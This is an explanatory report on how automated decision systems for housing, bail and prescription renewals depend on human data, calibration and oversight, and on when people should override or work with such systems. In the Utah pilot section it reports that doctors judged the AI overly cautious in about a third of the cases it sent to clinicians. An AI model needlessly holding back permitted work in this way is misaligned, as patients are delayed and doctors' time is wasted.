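# How Far AI Decision Systems Depend on Human Data, Calibration and Oversight

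## How a system comes to recommend who gets a scarce resource

Automated decision systems are computer programs that turn records about people into a score, a ranking or a recommendation, which an organisation uses to decide what to do about each person. Courts consult them before releasing defendants, hospitals use them to spot patients who may be developing sepsis, and welfare agencies use them to sort applications. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count in which more than 60% of Americans lived in a jurisdiction that used a pretrial risk assessment tool.

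Many of these are resource decisions, which determine who or what receives something scarce, such as an organ, a benefit, an inspection or a specialist's time. Housing for homeless people is one of the better documented cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, about 800 long-term housing units came free in 2019, and more than 2,000 eligible households were assessed for them. *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (Centre for Social Data Analytics, 2020) gives these figures and explains how the county's scoring tool, the Allegheny Housing Assessment, works. The county has used the tool since August 2020.

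In a simpler, invented case, a city has 100 supported-housing places to fill this year, each a subsidised flat with a caseworker's help, and 1,000 people have applied. The city wants a program to recommend whom to consider first.

### Choosing a target and collecting past cases

City officials first decide what outcome the program should predict, which is called the target. They want to house the people who would come to most harm without a place, but city databases don't record harm. They do record shelter stays, so the officials settle on "at least one night in an emergency shelter within 12 months". The shelter stay is a proxy, a recorded quantity used as the target because nobody recorded the outcome that matters.

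Allegheny's designers had the same difficulty. They wanted to predict chronic homelessness or the harm it does, but county records showed only people's contacts with services. They tried four proxies: a psychiatric hospital stay, repeated emergency-room visits, a jail booking, and use of substance-use services. They dropped the last, partly because a person who enters treatment may be getting better. They acknowledged that the other proxies have faults too. Someone with no transport may be sicker than someone who visits the emergency room often, yet appear to be at lower risk in the data.

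In 2025 the county added a fourth outcome to the target, any shelter stay or contact with street outreach within a year. It gave this outcome half the weight in the score and split the rest equally among the original three. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), women's share of the single applicants with the top score fell from 30% to 23%. The department attributes this to the new outcome, since 38% of the men and 26% of the women were homeless at some point in the following year. It still concluded that the update did not substantially shift who gets housing, which seems to understate the change in its own figures.

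Once they have a target, the city's analysts collect past cases. Each case pairs what the city knew about an applicant on the day they applied with what happened afterwards. Caseworkers, hospital billing clerks and jail staff entered this data for their own purposes, and applicants supplied some of it in interviews. The analysts rarely create any of it themselves. Allegheny's current model draws on 18,008 assessments from 2016 to 2024, linked to records of jail stays, medical claims, benefits and child-welfare referrals.

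### The outcomes nobody sees

Records of past cases lack some of the outcomes a model needs to learn from, and bail is the clearest example. The court finds out whether released defendants come back for trial, but nobody learns what jailed defendants would have done if released. This is known as the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are visible only for cases where an earlier human decision allowed them to occur. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, compared five ways of treating jailed defendants' unknown outcomes when building models from Pennsylvania court records.

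*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses the consequence in symbols. Let X be the facts on file, Y the outcome, and D = 1 a human decision that lets the outcome be observed. The builder wants P(Y | X), the chance of the outcome given the file. Training on the visible cases yields P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance given both the file and that human decision. The two differ when judges act on information that isn't in the file. Suppose two defendants have identical records, but one seems steady in the courtroom and is released while the other is jailed. The model is trained only on the released defendant's outcome, so it will assign that defendant's risk to everyone with the same record.

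The gap also limits later testing. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a lender whose staff had approved some loans and refused others. When a model rejected a loan that staff had approved, analysts could look up whether the borrower had repaid, but when it approved one that staff had refused, there was no repayment record to check.

In housing, the records don't show what would have happened to the people who got a place if they hadn't got one. If the city trains on everyone, applicants who resemble last year's successful ones will appear to be at low risk, because housing kept those people out of the shelters. Allegheny now trains only on people who did not receive housing, so that its component scores estimate risk without it. To compensate for leaving out the others, it gives extra weight to applicants who were likely to get a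 place but didn't. In the usual version of this method, an unhoused person who had an 80% chance of a place counts as five people, because four in five people like them got housing and were left out of the data. The correction works only if the records contain everything that influenced the earlier decisions.

### Fitting the model and checking its calibration

Fitting is the step the computer does mostly alone. It uses a method the analysts picked to search for the combination of recorded facts that best reproduces the known outcomes. The analysts keep some cases back to test the result.

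A common measure of how well a model ranks people is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5. For homelessness, Allegheny's old score had an AUC of 0.54, and the updated one had 0.68.

They can also ask whether the probabilities are right. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose the city's model sorts its applicants like this:

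| Predicted chance of a shelter stay without a place | Applicants | Expected shelter stays |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 |
| 20% | 300 | 60 |
| 10% | 400 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 220 |

If the model is well calibrated, about 60 of the 200 people with a score of 30% would later stay in a shelter if the city housed none of them, and the scores in the other rows would be similarly accurate. The analysts cannot test this by housing no one, so they check the scores against what happened to earlier applicants who did not get housing.

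A model can pass one test and fail the other. If every score in the table were halved, the same 100 people would still be on top, but 60 of the 200 people with a score of 15% would end up in a shelter. A model that gave all 1,000 applicants a score of 22% would be perfectly calibrated, since 220 of them will have a stay, but useless for choosing among them. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, reports that calibration is the measure that studies of machine-learned medical models most often leave out. How much the omission matters depends on how the scores are used. If every score is half what it should be, a city that takes the top 100 still picks the same people, but one that acts whenever risk passes 25% would miss 200 people.

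### Setting a threshold

The threshold is the score above which a case gets the resource or the scrutiny. Liu and colleagues say it can be set by the budget or by how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other. The city's budget sets the threshold just below 60%, which admits exactly 100 people. Suppose instead that officials judge turning away someone who then lands in a shelter to be three times as bad as housing someone who would have managed. If p is the model's predicted risk for an applicant, giving that person a place is worthwhile when 3p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 25%. 300 applicants meet that standard, but there are only 100 places.

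A well-calibrated risk score does not settle who ought to get a flat, because the scores are equally accurate however the flats are allocated. Suppose 100 flats are available, and a flat lowers the risk of a shelter stay from 60% to 50% in the highest-risk group, where many people need more care than a caseworker can give, and from 30% to 5% in the next group. Giving all 100 flats to the highest-risk group prevents 10 shelter stays, while giving them to half of the next group prevents 25.

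In Liu and colleagues' notation, Y(0) is a person's outcome without the resource and Y(1) is their outcome with it. Ranking by need uses the expected value of Y(0) given the person's file. Ranking by benefit uses the expected difference between Y(1) and Y(0), which is harder to estimate because no one experiences both outcomes. Ranking by need has defenders, and homeless services in the United States generally use it, while medical triage often ranks by expected improvement. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) objects that many housing algorithms go from predicting risk to allocating homes without any argument for that step or for which harms should count.

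After people are scored, other rules also affect who gets housing. Under the scheme Allegheny County published in 2020, some beds are only for veterans, young people or those fleeing domestic violence, and a vacant bed goes to whoever has waited longest in the highest priority group eligible for it.

### Watching it afterwards

The last step, monitoring, has no end date. Allegheny's staff check the daily scores for drift and unusual distributions, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (2023), a web page the county has kept up to date. They also tested the updated model on live assessments from spring 2025. Of the people it gave its top score, 19.0% had a shelter or outreach contact within two weeks, compared with 15.2% of the old model's top scorers and 8.3% of all applicants. Staff could not run the same check on hospital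 outcomes because medical claims take months to arrive.

A model can also become less accurate when conditions change. When the tool launched in 2020, its builders warned that the pandemic had cut jail bookings and emergency-room visits, so people would look less risky than similar people had before. When scores do not match outcomes, analysts recalibrate the scores by adjusting them to fit the outcomes of the new place or time.

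### Points formulas, risk scores, learned models and language models

The oldest kind of system is a fixed points formula. The VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that over a thousand North American communities have used to assess homeless people, adds up points for answers about health, housing history and daily life. Its vendor chose the points, and the Centre for Social Data Analytics found little information on how it did so. In Los Angeles the total runs from 0 to 17. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) gives the city's cut-offs at the time: 12 or more for permanent supportive housing, 7 or less for short-term rental help, and either one for scores in between. Points also help rank patients for donated livers.

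A statistical risk score is also a sum of weighted facts, but a computer estimates the weights from past outcomes. Allegheny's 2020 tool used three such models, each of which kept between 25 and 77 of 1,106 candidate facts. The 2025 version uses random forests, which average the results of many decision trees and can pick up combinations of facts that a simple sum would miss. People usually call this a machine-learned model, though the line between machine learning and statistics is a matter of convention. The 2025 version no longer has a short list of weights that people can read.

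*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) makes a more useful distinction, between software that applies a rule people have already written and software that works out the rule from examples. The choice between them affects who gets help. The Centre for Social Data Analytics simulated the allocation of 415 beds for single people using the questionnaire and then its own model, with the same business rules. Both methods selected the same people for 176 of the beds and different people for the other 239.

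Developers train general-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, on text rather than on the outcomes of housing cases, so the nearest thing to a target is the wording of the request. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) had two models judge pairs of real households in St. Louis, assembled the answers into rankings, and then repeated the process. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, agreement between the two rankings from the same model ranged from 0.03 to 0.48. These were small models, far weaker than today's best, run on the researchers' own machines to protect the records. Each run also compared only about 40% of the possible pairs, which may explain some of the instability. The group's follow-up, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), tested three small models for circular choices within a run (A over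 B, B over C, C over A) and for different rankings between runs. The model with the fewest circular choices was never the most stable from run to run. Larger models may score differently, but an agency would need to run both checks before relying on one.

### Who acts on the output

Any of these systems can leave more or less of the final decision to people. If the system only advises, a caseworker in the invented city sees "60%" beside a name and then decides. If caseworkers review its choices, the top 100 get offers unless a caseworker objects within the week. If the process is fully automated, the letters go out overnight without anyone having looked at the cases.

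These distinctions are less clear in practice. Allegheny describes its tool as decision support, yet the score helps determine a person's place on the waiting list before any bed is free. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023) describes a US county where workers who think a score misses someone's vulnerability can, in rare cases, file a request for priority. A human decision that departs from the system's recommendation is called an override. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, is piloting AI review of some treatment requests, with clinicians checking refusals. In interviews for *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025), 13 people who shape housing policy in Los Angeles were open to an AI matching tool as long as human decision-makers worked alongside it.

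People disagree about whether a final human review improves the decisions. Some argue that the system should replace case-by-case human judgement because a rule fitted to past outcomes predicts better than professionals do. Others argue that the system and the professional should decide together because each can catch things the other misses. A third view is that people make the decisions through the target, data, threshold and rules they build into the system, whether or not anyone looks at the individual file.

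## The case for letting the system decide

The argument for replacing case-by-case judgement is older than the computers that now run these systems. Paul Meehl, a University of Minnesota psychologist who also treated patients, compared two ways of making predictions about people in his short 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A clinical prediction is the conclusion a professional reaches after reading the file and perhaps discussing it with colleagues, while a statistical prediction comes from putting the facts into a formula or table. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both methods on outcomes such as college grades, parole violations and recovery from mental illness. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the professionals.

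In one of these studies, Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year students' grades with those of a formula. The counsellors had interviewed the students and looked at several test results, while the formula used only high school rank and one aptitude score. The formula was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

### The formula's record

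By the 1990s researchers had made 136 comparisons of predictions by formulas and by professionals. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl counted 64 in which the formula was clearly more accurate, 64 in which the two were about equal, and 8 in which the professionals were more accurate. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled the results in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and professionals in 6% to 16%. The formulas kept their lead regardless of the professionals' experience, and the lead grew when the evidence included a clinical interview.

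Nearly half of the 136 comparisons were ties, so the evidence that formulas are rarely worse than professionals is stronger than the evidence that they are better. A tie still favours the formula when professionals' time is scarce, because a formula costs almost nothing to run. But these studies tested who should combine the facts, not who should collect them, and the facts could include interviewers' ratings. A hospital could accept every result and still need a nurse to record how ill a patient looks.

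### Why a crude rule can beat an expert

In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that the formula need not even be a good one. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* examines weighted sums whose weights were not fitted to the outcome. In one example, Dawes had three facts about each of a group of graduate students at the University of Oregon (a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college). He combined these facts in several ways and measured how well each result correlated with the ratings that professors gave the students some years later. A correlation of 0 means no relation to those ratings, and 1 means a perfect match.

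| Method of rating the students | Correlation with professors' later ratings |
|---|---|
| The admissions committee's own ratings | 0.19 |
| A formula that imitates the committee | 0.25 |
| Random weights, all pointing in the sensible direction | 0.39 |
| Weights fitted to some students and tested on others | 0.38 |
| Equal weights | 0.48 |

The imitation formula shows that part of the committee's trouble is inconsistency. Dawes's method estimates how much weight the committee usually gave each fact, then applies those same weights to every student. People weigh the same facts differently on a Monday morning and a Friday afternoon, or after a run of weak applicants.

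Some algebra shows what this costs. Let J be a person's rating, M the rating they would give if they always followed their own usual policy, and E the variation from one occasion to the next, so that J = M + E. If E has nothing to do with M or with the outcome Y, then

corr(J, Y) = corr(M, Y) × SD(M) / SD(J),

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose E accounts for half the variance in a caseworker's ratings. The ratio of the spreads is then about 0.71, and a policy that would have correlated 0.50 with the outcome correlates only 0.35 in practice.

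Inconsistency was the smaller problem at Oregon, though. Removing it raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.25, while equal weights raised it to 0.48, so the committee's usual weights were also poor. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committee, because professors could rate only the students it had admitted. The committee had rated most of those students highly, and such a narrow range of ratings tends to lower the correlation.

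Equal weights beat fitted ones here because the sample was small, and weights fitted to a small sample reflect its chance patterns. Some designers now simplify weights deliberately for this reason. *Psychological AI* describes a method for predicting missed court dates that selects a few facts, fits their weights and then rounds them. The paper also shows that using a formula does not guarantee good predictions. US courts have consulted COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, for more than a million defendants, yet it predicted no better than low-paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

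Dawes was clear that people still had to choose which facts to add up. The algebra also depends on E being noise. If E partly reflects something the person noticed that isn't in the file, removing E makes the forecast worse.

### Judges and bail in New York

Bail decisions can help show whether people depart from a rule because they know something it misses or because their judgment is inconsistent. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied 758,027 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013 whose release was up to a judge. Judges released about 74% of them. Under state law, judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained their model to predict missed court dates. The model used gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to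 the errors left by the previous ones. Its inputs were the current charge, criminal record and age, but not race or sex.

Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed court. Those releases look like mistakes, but they don't prove that the model would choose better overall. The judges may have jailed the worst of that group for good reasons that aren't in the file. Court records can't confirm this because they don't show whether the jailed defendants would have missed court if released, which is known as the selective labels problem.

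The researchers got around this problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Within a given courthouse and shift, chance largely determined which judge a defendant faced, so lenient and strict judges saw similar people. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The court later learns which of the 90 missed court. The model then picks 10 of those 90 to jail, starting with those it rates riskiest. That leaves 80 released people, as with the strict judge, all with known outcomes. If fewer of the model's 80 miss court than of the strict judge's 80, the model chose the extra 10 to jail better than the strict judge did.

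The model needed to jail only about half as many additional people as the stricter judges did to get the same fall in missed court dates. The method assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at spotting things outside the file. It can also test only the effect of jailing more people, so it can't show what would happen if the court released someone whom even the lenient judges had jailed.

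The study's best-known numbers come from a broader simulation in which the model decides every case. With the number of people in jail held constant, the model cut missed court dates (labeled "crime" in the study) by up to about 25%. With missed court dates held constant, it cut jailing by up to about 42%. These figures need a stronger assumption than the leniency comparison, because the researchers had to estimate jailed defendants' outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. They checked how much the gains would shrink if the jailed defendants were riskier than they looked. They also found that the model's choices would reduce arrests for violent crime, and that a court could use the model to lower the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail without giving up the other gains.

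Like Dawes, Kleinberg and colleagues then built a model to imitate the judges, and it too outperformed the real ones. Much of what made individual judges depart from their common pattern, perhaps mood or the defendant's manner in court, seems to have misled them. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a later estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

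This is strong evidence about prediction, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a court handed over its decisions, because no court did so and a later randomised bail trial in Wisconsin was less encouraging about a scoring tool acting alone.

### Broken legs

Meehl supplied the best-known objection to his own conclusion. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the 90%. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in its data, but a person understands at once that a broken leg makes the trip unlikely.

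A fact justifies overriding the formula only if it is rare, absent from the file, and enough to settle the matter almost by itself. Professionals do meet such facts. For example, a patient asking for a routine refill may have learned yesterday that she is pregnant. But Dawes, Meehl and the psychologist David Faust argued in *Science* in 1989 that people think they have found such exceptions too often. When clinicians were free to depart from a formula's answer, they made more wrong changes than right ones.

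A sensible person can easily make a formula's results worse by overriding it. Imagine a formula that makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 800 right. A caseworker overrides 100 of them. Ten are true "broken legs", cases where a fact the formula lacks makes its prediction wrong, and the caseworker corrects all ten. The other 90 merely seem unusual, and the formula was right about 72 of them. The caseworker fixes 28 errors and introduces 72, so the number of correct predictions falls from 800 to 756, even though the caseworker caught every broken leg.

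If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overrides help only when the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases people change. This formula is wrong in 20% of cases overall, so its users must pick out cases where it is wrong more than two and a half times as often. A confirmed broken leg is easily enough to justify an override, but an impression that someone is steadier than their record suggests probably isn't.

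Supporters of replacement propose writing the exceptions into the system. If pregnancy changes whether a drug is safe, the program should check for it every time, whereas a person may remember to ask only when something prompts them. This works for exceptions somebody has thought of in advance, but Meehl's example is persuasive because nobody lists every reason why a professor might stay at home.

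### General-purpose models

Each formula in these studies did one job, and most needed past cases with known outcomes, as Allegheny County's housing model does. A general-purpose language model can answer from a case file and written guidelines, without any local cases to learn from. It can also read free text, including the notes most likely to mention an exceptional fact such as a broken leg. On this argument, the human contribution should shrink as the models improve, and they have improved quickly.

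*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) finds that on well-defined tasks, AI systems have often gone from well below expert level to at or above it within one to two years. On graduate-level science questions written in 2023, specialists scored 65% and the best model 39%. Within about a year, models had passed the specialists. On 304 difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a system built on language models was right at least 80% of the time. The 21 physicians tested averaged 20%, but they were generalists, and the researchers had barred them from using search engines or asking colleagues.

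The same paper lists areas where people kept an advantage, including long projects, unfamiliar problems and knowing when they are wrong. Most of its figures for these areas come from models from 2023 to 2025, which are now well out of date, and it notes that the human lead had been shrinking on one test after another. In 2023, for example, people scored 92% on a set of everyday research questions and a leading model scored 15%, but later systems narrowed that gap substantially.

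Consistency is one of two complications in applying these results to resource decisions. It was the formula's original advantage, since a points formula gives the same file the same score every time, but the rankings from Pokharel and colleagues' small language models changed from run to run. Advocates of replacement therefore can't just cite the old result and assume that larger models are more consistent.

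The other complication is that a system can need fewer local records without needing less from people. Margondai and colleagues note that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13 and that developers train language models on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. An agency that uses such a model has less work to do for each new task, but people wrote much of the training text and also write the guidelines the model applies.

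### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing what happens when a physician no longer approves each prescription renewal. On 6 January 2026 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose chatbot handles renewal requests. Doctors' time is scarce, and the system decides which requests need a doctor.

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how the system renews a prescription. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and passes the case to a Utah-licensed doctor if the dose or schedule has changed. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and overdue blood tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to the pharmacy.

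The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, and about 190 drugs are eligible. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the system, but patients kept their right to sue.

Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah reduces physician review in stages. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a post on a health-care blog, the company's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the renewals go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second stage as a check on 10% of cases and the third as random sampling.

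In August 2026 the pilot was still in its first stage, with a doctor approving every renewal. Fierce Healthcare reports the results of the first five months:

- The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations.
- When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals.
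- Where the system had passed a case to a clinician on medical grounds, doctors agreed with it 69% of the time and called it overly cautious in the rest.

The 97% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the second doctor saw only cases in which the first had withheld agreement, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. All of these doctors also worked for Doctronic. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, gives a fairer comparison, reporting that clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. It also says that an outside evaluation has begun and that the pilot has dropped one drug from its list.

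Agreement with doctors is a strange test for this view, because if a system were better than doctors, some of the disagreements would be the doctors' mistakes. Meehl compared the predictions of formulas and clinicians with what later happened to the patients. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. It had scheduled most measures of benefit for later stages.

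People also still did much of the work. Nonalgorithmic cites company data, published by the Utah radio station KUER, showing that the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter, of the 2,317 requests it received from January to September. The 72% therefore probably leaves out requests that ended before the system reached a recommendation.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wanted the pilot stopped, and complained in its letter of 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that the board's members worried about side effects and drug interactions. This is the broken-leg objection in a medical setting, and one response is to give the system more of the patient's record. In May the state's AI office considered, in a *Policy Memorandum* (2026), whether to require access to a patient's existing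 health record, and the slides for the board list better access to records among the pilot's improvements.

Utah has nonetheless gone further, approving three more health pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). A draft state law of 24 November would confine such systems to temporary, audited agreements with the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft counts a review as meaningful only if a licensed clinician evaluates the specific output before it reaches the patient and has the power to change it. Checking a sample of outputs would not count, nor would releasing an output unless someone objects. Whoever controls a system that acts before such a review could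 be sued for malpractice as a health-care provider, and no agreement could waive that liability.

### What replacement has to show

The older studies give this view a good starting point, but its supporters have to make the case again for each kind of decision. In Utah, that would mean comparing bad reactions, hospital visits and gaps in treatment between patients whose renewals the system handled alone and similar patients whose renewals doctors handled. Random assignment would give the cleanest comparison. In decisions like bail, some outcomes are missing because no one can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The comparison then needs something like New York's lenient judges, who released defendants that stricter judges would have jailed.

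The model also has to predict the right outcome. A model that predicts missed court dates better than a judge should make the decision only if missed court dates are what the court should care about. A model's advantage must also last as patients, drugs and local practice change, with fewer people reviewing individual cases and noticing when something has gone wrong.

Supporters must also show that human intervention does more harm than good even when an agency designs it carefully. The experiments that Margondai and colleagues review help their case, because people working with AI often did worse than the stronger of the two alone. But of the caseworker's 100 overrides, the 90 doubtful ones did the harm. If the agency had allowed overrides only for a confirmed fact missing from the file, the caseworker would have made just the ten good changes, and the total would have risen from 800 to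 810.

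## The case for combining the system with human judgement

Supporters of combining people with AI systems think gains like the caseworker's ten good overrides are common enough to design for. They believe an organisation that hands its decisions over to the system loses any knowledge its staff had that the system lacked.

### What people are meant to add

A model can use only digitised information, and *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) bases much of its case on this limit. A model trained on X-rays has only the pixels, while a radiologist can also question the patient or look up the medical history. People may also know about rare events, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example. They gain experience continuously, whereas developers update a model only from time to time, so staff may be the first to notice that a new drug or a closed shelter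 has changed what the old data meant. The system, however, can process far more data and detect smaller variations in it.

The Glasgow-Blatchford score uses nine facts to rate the risk to a patient with stomach or gut bleeding. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) notes that doctors deciding whether to admit a patient may also consider whether the patient takes blood thinners, which is not one of the nine. A supporter of replacing doctors' judgement with the score would add blood thinners to it, while a supporter of combining the two would expect doctors to find another missing fact soon.

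People may also have goals other than accuracy. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, want joint decisions to serve accountability, equity and human values as well. For example, a caseworker might try to house a family near the children's school, even though the system's target doesn't include distance to school.

### Augmentation and complementarity

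Formal versions of this view compare expected losses. A loss measures how bad an error is, and the expected loss is the average loss over the cases an organisation will face. Let L(person) be the expected loss when the person decides alone, L(AI) when the system decides alone, and L(both) when the person decides with the system's help.

- Augmentation means that L(both) < L(person).
- Complementarity means that L(both) is smaller than L(person) and also smaller than L(AI).

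In most experiments, people with good AI support do better than people without it but worse than the AI alone. This is augmentation without complementarity, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either alone. For example, if a doctor makes 12 errors in 100 cases, the AI makes 8, and the doctor using the AI makes 10, complementarity would require 7 or fewer. The difference matters to a hospital that could run the AI alone, because keeping the doctor involved would mean paying salaries and making two more errors per 100 cases.

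Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show where the benefit goes. For squared error and similar losses,

L(person) − L(both) = value of the AI's new information − cost of using it badly.

The first term is the most that a perfect reasoner could gain by seeing the AI's output in addition to what the person already knows. It can't be negative, because a perfect reasoner could always ignore the AI. So if AI advice makes someone's decisions worse, the cause is how they used it.

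### Why independent errors matter more than skill

Imagine a caseworker and an AI system that each estimate how many weeks an applicant will spend in a shelter next year. Neither is too high or too low on average. The caseworker's errors have a variance of 4, so a typical error is about two weeks. The AI's errors have a variance of 1, or about one week. The city combines the estimates, giving weight w to the caseworker and 1 − w to the AI. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the variance of the combined error is

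4w² + (1 − w)² + 4ρw(1 − w),

which is smallest when w = (1 − 2ρ) / (5 − 4ρ).

| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the caseworker | Variance with the best weights | Variance with weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Variance with a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.75 |

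If the errors are independent, the best mix has a variance of 0.8, lower than the AI's 1, even though the caseworker is much less accurate than the AI. A plain average has a variance of 1.25, so the city would do better to use the AI alone. The caseworker contributes less as the errors become more correlated, and at a correlation of 0.5 the best weight on the caseworker is zero.

Hiring a more accurate caseworker may not help. Someone with an error variance of 2 also gets a weight of zero if their errors have a correlation of about 0.71 with the AI's. Adding someone with an error variance of 9, but whose errors are independent of the AI's, would reduce the error variance from 1 to 0.9. When the city chooses whom to pair with its system, whether a person has information the system lacks matters more than how accurate they are alone.

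### Counting the same evidence twice

To combine two opinions well, a person has to judge how much evidence they share. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined the patient and raises a flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both raise a flag on independent evidence, it is 83.1%. But if the two always react to the same features of the same X-ray, the chance is still 6.5% after the second flag.

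Radiologists give the AI's information too little weight and treat overlapping evidence as independent, which is called correlation neglect, according to a 2023 working paper by Nikhil Agarwal and three co-authors. The paper's abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023).

Amin and colleagues model the problem with a pool of equally informative cues. The person averages some of the cues and the AI averages others, and the overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. In the shelter example, the AI's variance is a quarter of the caseworker's, so the AI must use four times as many cues, say 40 to the caseworker's 10. An error correlation of 0.5 then means that all 10 of the caseworker's cues are among the AI's 40, which is why the caseworker's estimate adds nothing. A caseworker who knows how accurate each estimate is but neglects the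 overlap will still give their own estimate a weight of 0.2 and the AI's a weight of 0.8. The combined estimate then has a variance of 1.12, so there is augmentation, because this is far better than the caseworker's 4, but no complementarity, because it is worse than the AI's 1.

If a person already has fewer than half of the AI's cues, they do better with the AI than without it, even if they double-count the shared cues. If they already have more than half, a weak AI makes their judgement worse, because double-counting harms it more than the new cues help. Suppose the person's own cues are as informative as the background knowledge they start with, and the overlap is two-thirds. Using the AI then makes the person's judgement worse if the AI's information is less than about two-thirds as informative as the person's. Between that point and about 1.1 times as informative, the person and the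 AI do better together than either does alone. Above that, the AI does better alone. If the overlap is three-quarters or more, the combination never does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone will eventually outperform people assisted by AI if the AI keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way. In their model, this happens only because people double-count information that both they and the AI have, since a person who allowed for this overlap would never do worse than the AI alone. They also argue that the overlap should stay roughly constant as models improve, provided the models draw on the same kinds of records. Giving Utah's prescription system the patient's full health record would break that condition and could leave doctors with less to add.

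One remedy is to train the AI to predict what people miss. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) proves that this conflicts with another common goal, having the AI agree with people where they feel confident. A single model can fully achieve both goals only if people's confident judgements are always right or the same model happens to be best for both. The paper therefore recommends using more than one model.

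### When nobody knows how good the system is

The city could find the best weights because it knew both variances and the correlation. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study a person who knows how accurate their own estimates have been and can compare them with the AI's, but does not know how accurate the AI's estimates are. This is common. For example, a scientist can ask a language model to forecast a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but running the experiments to check the forecasts takes far longer.

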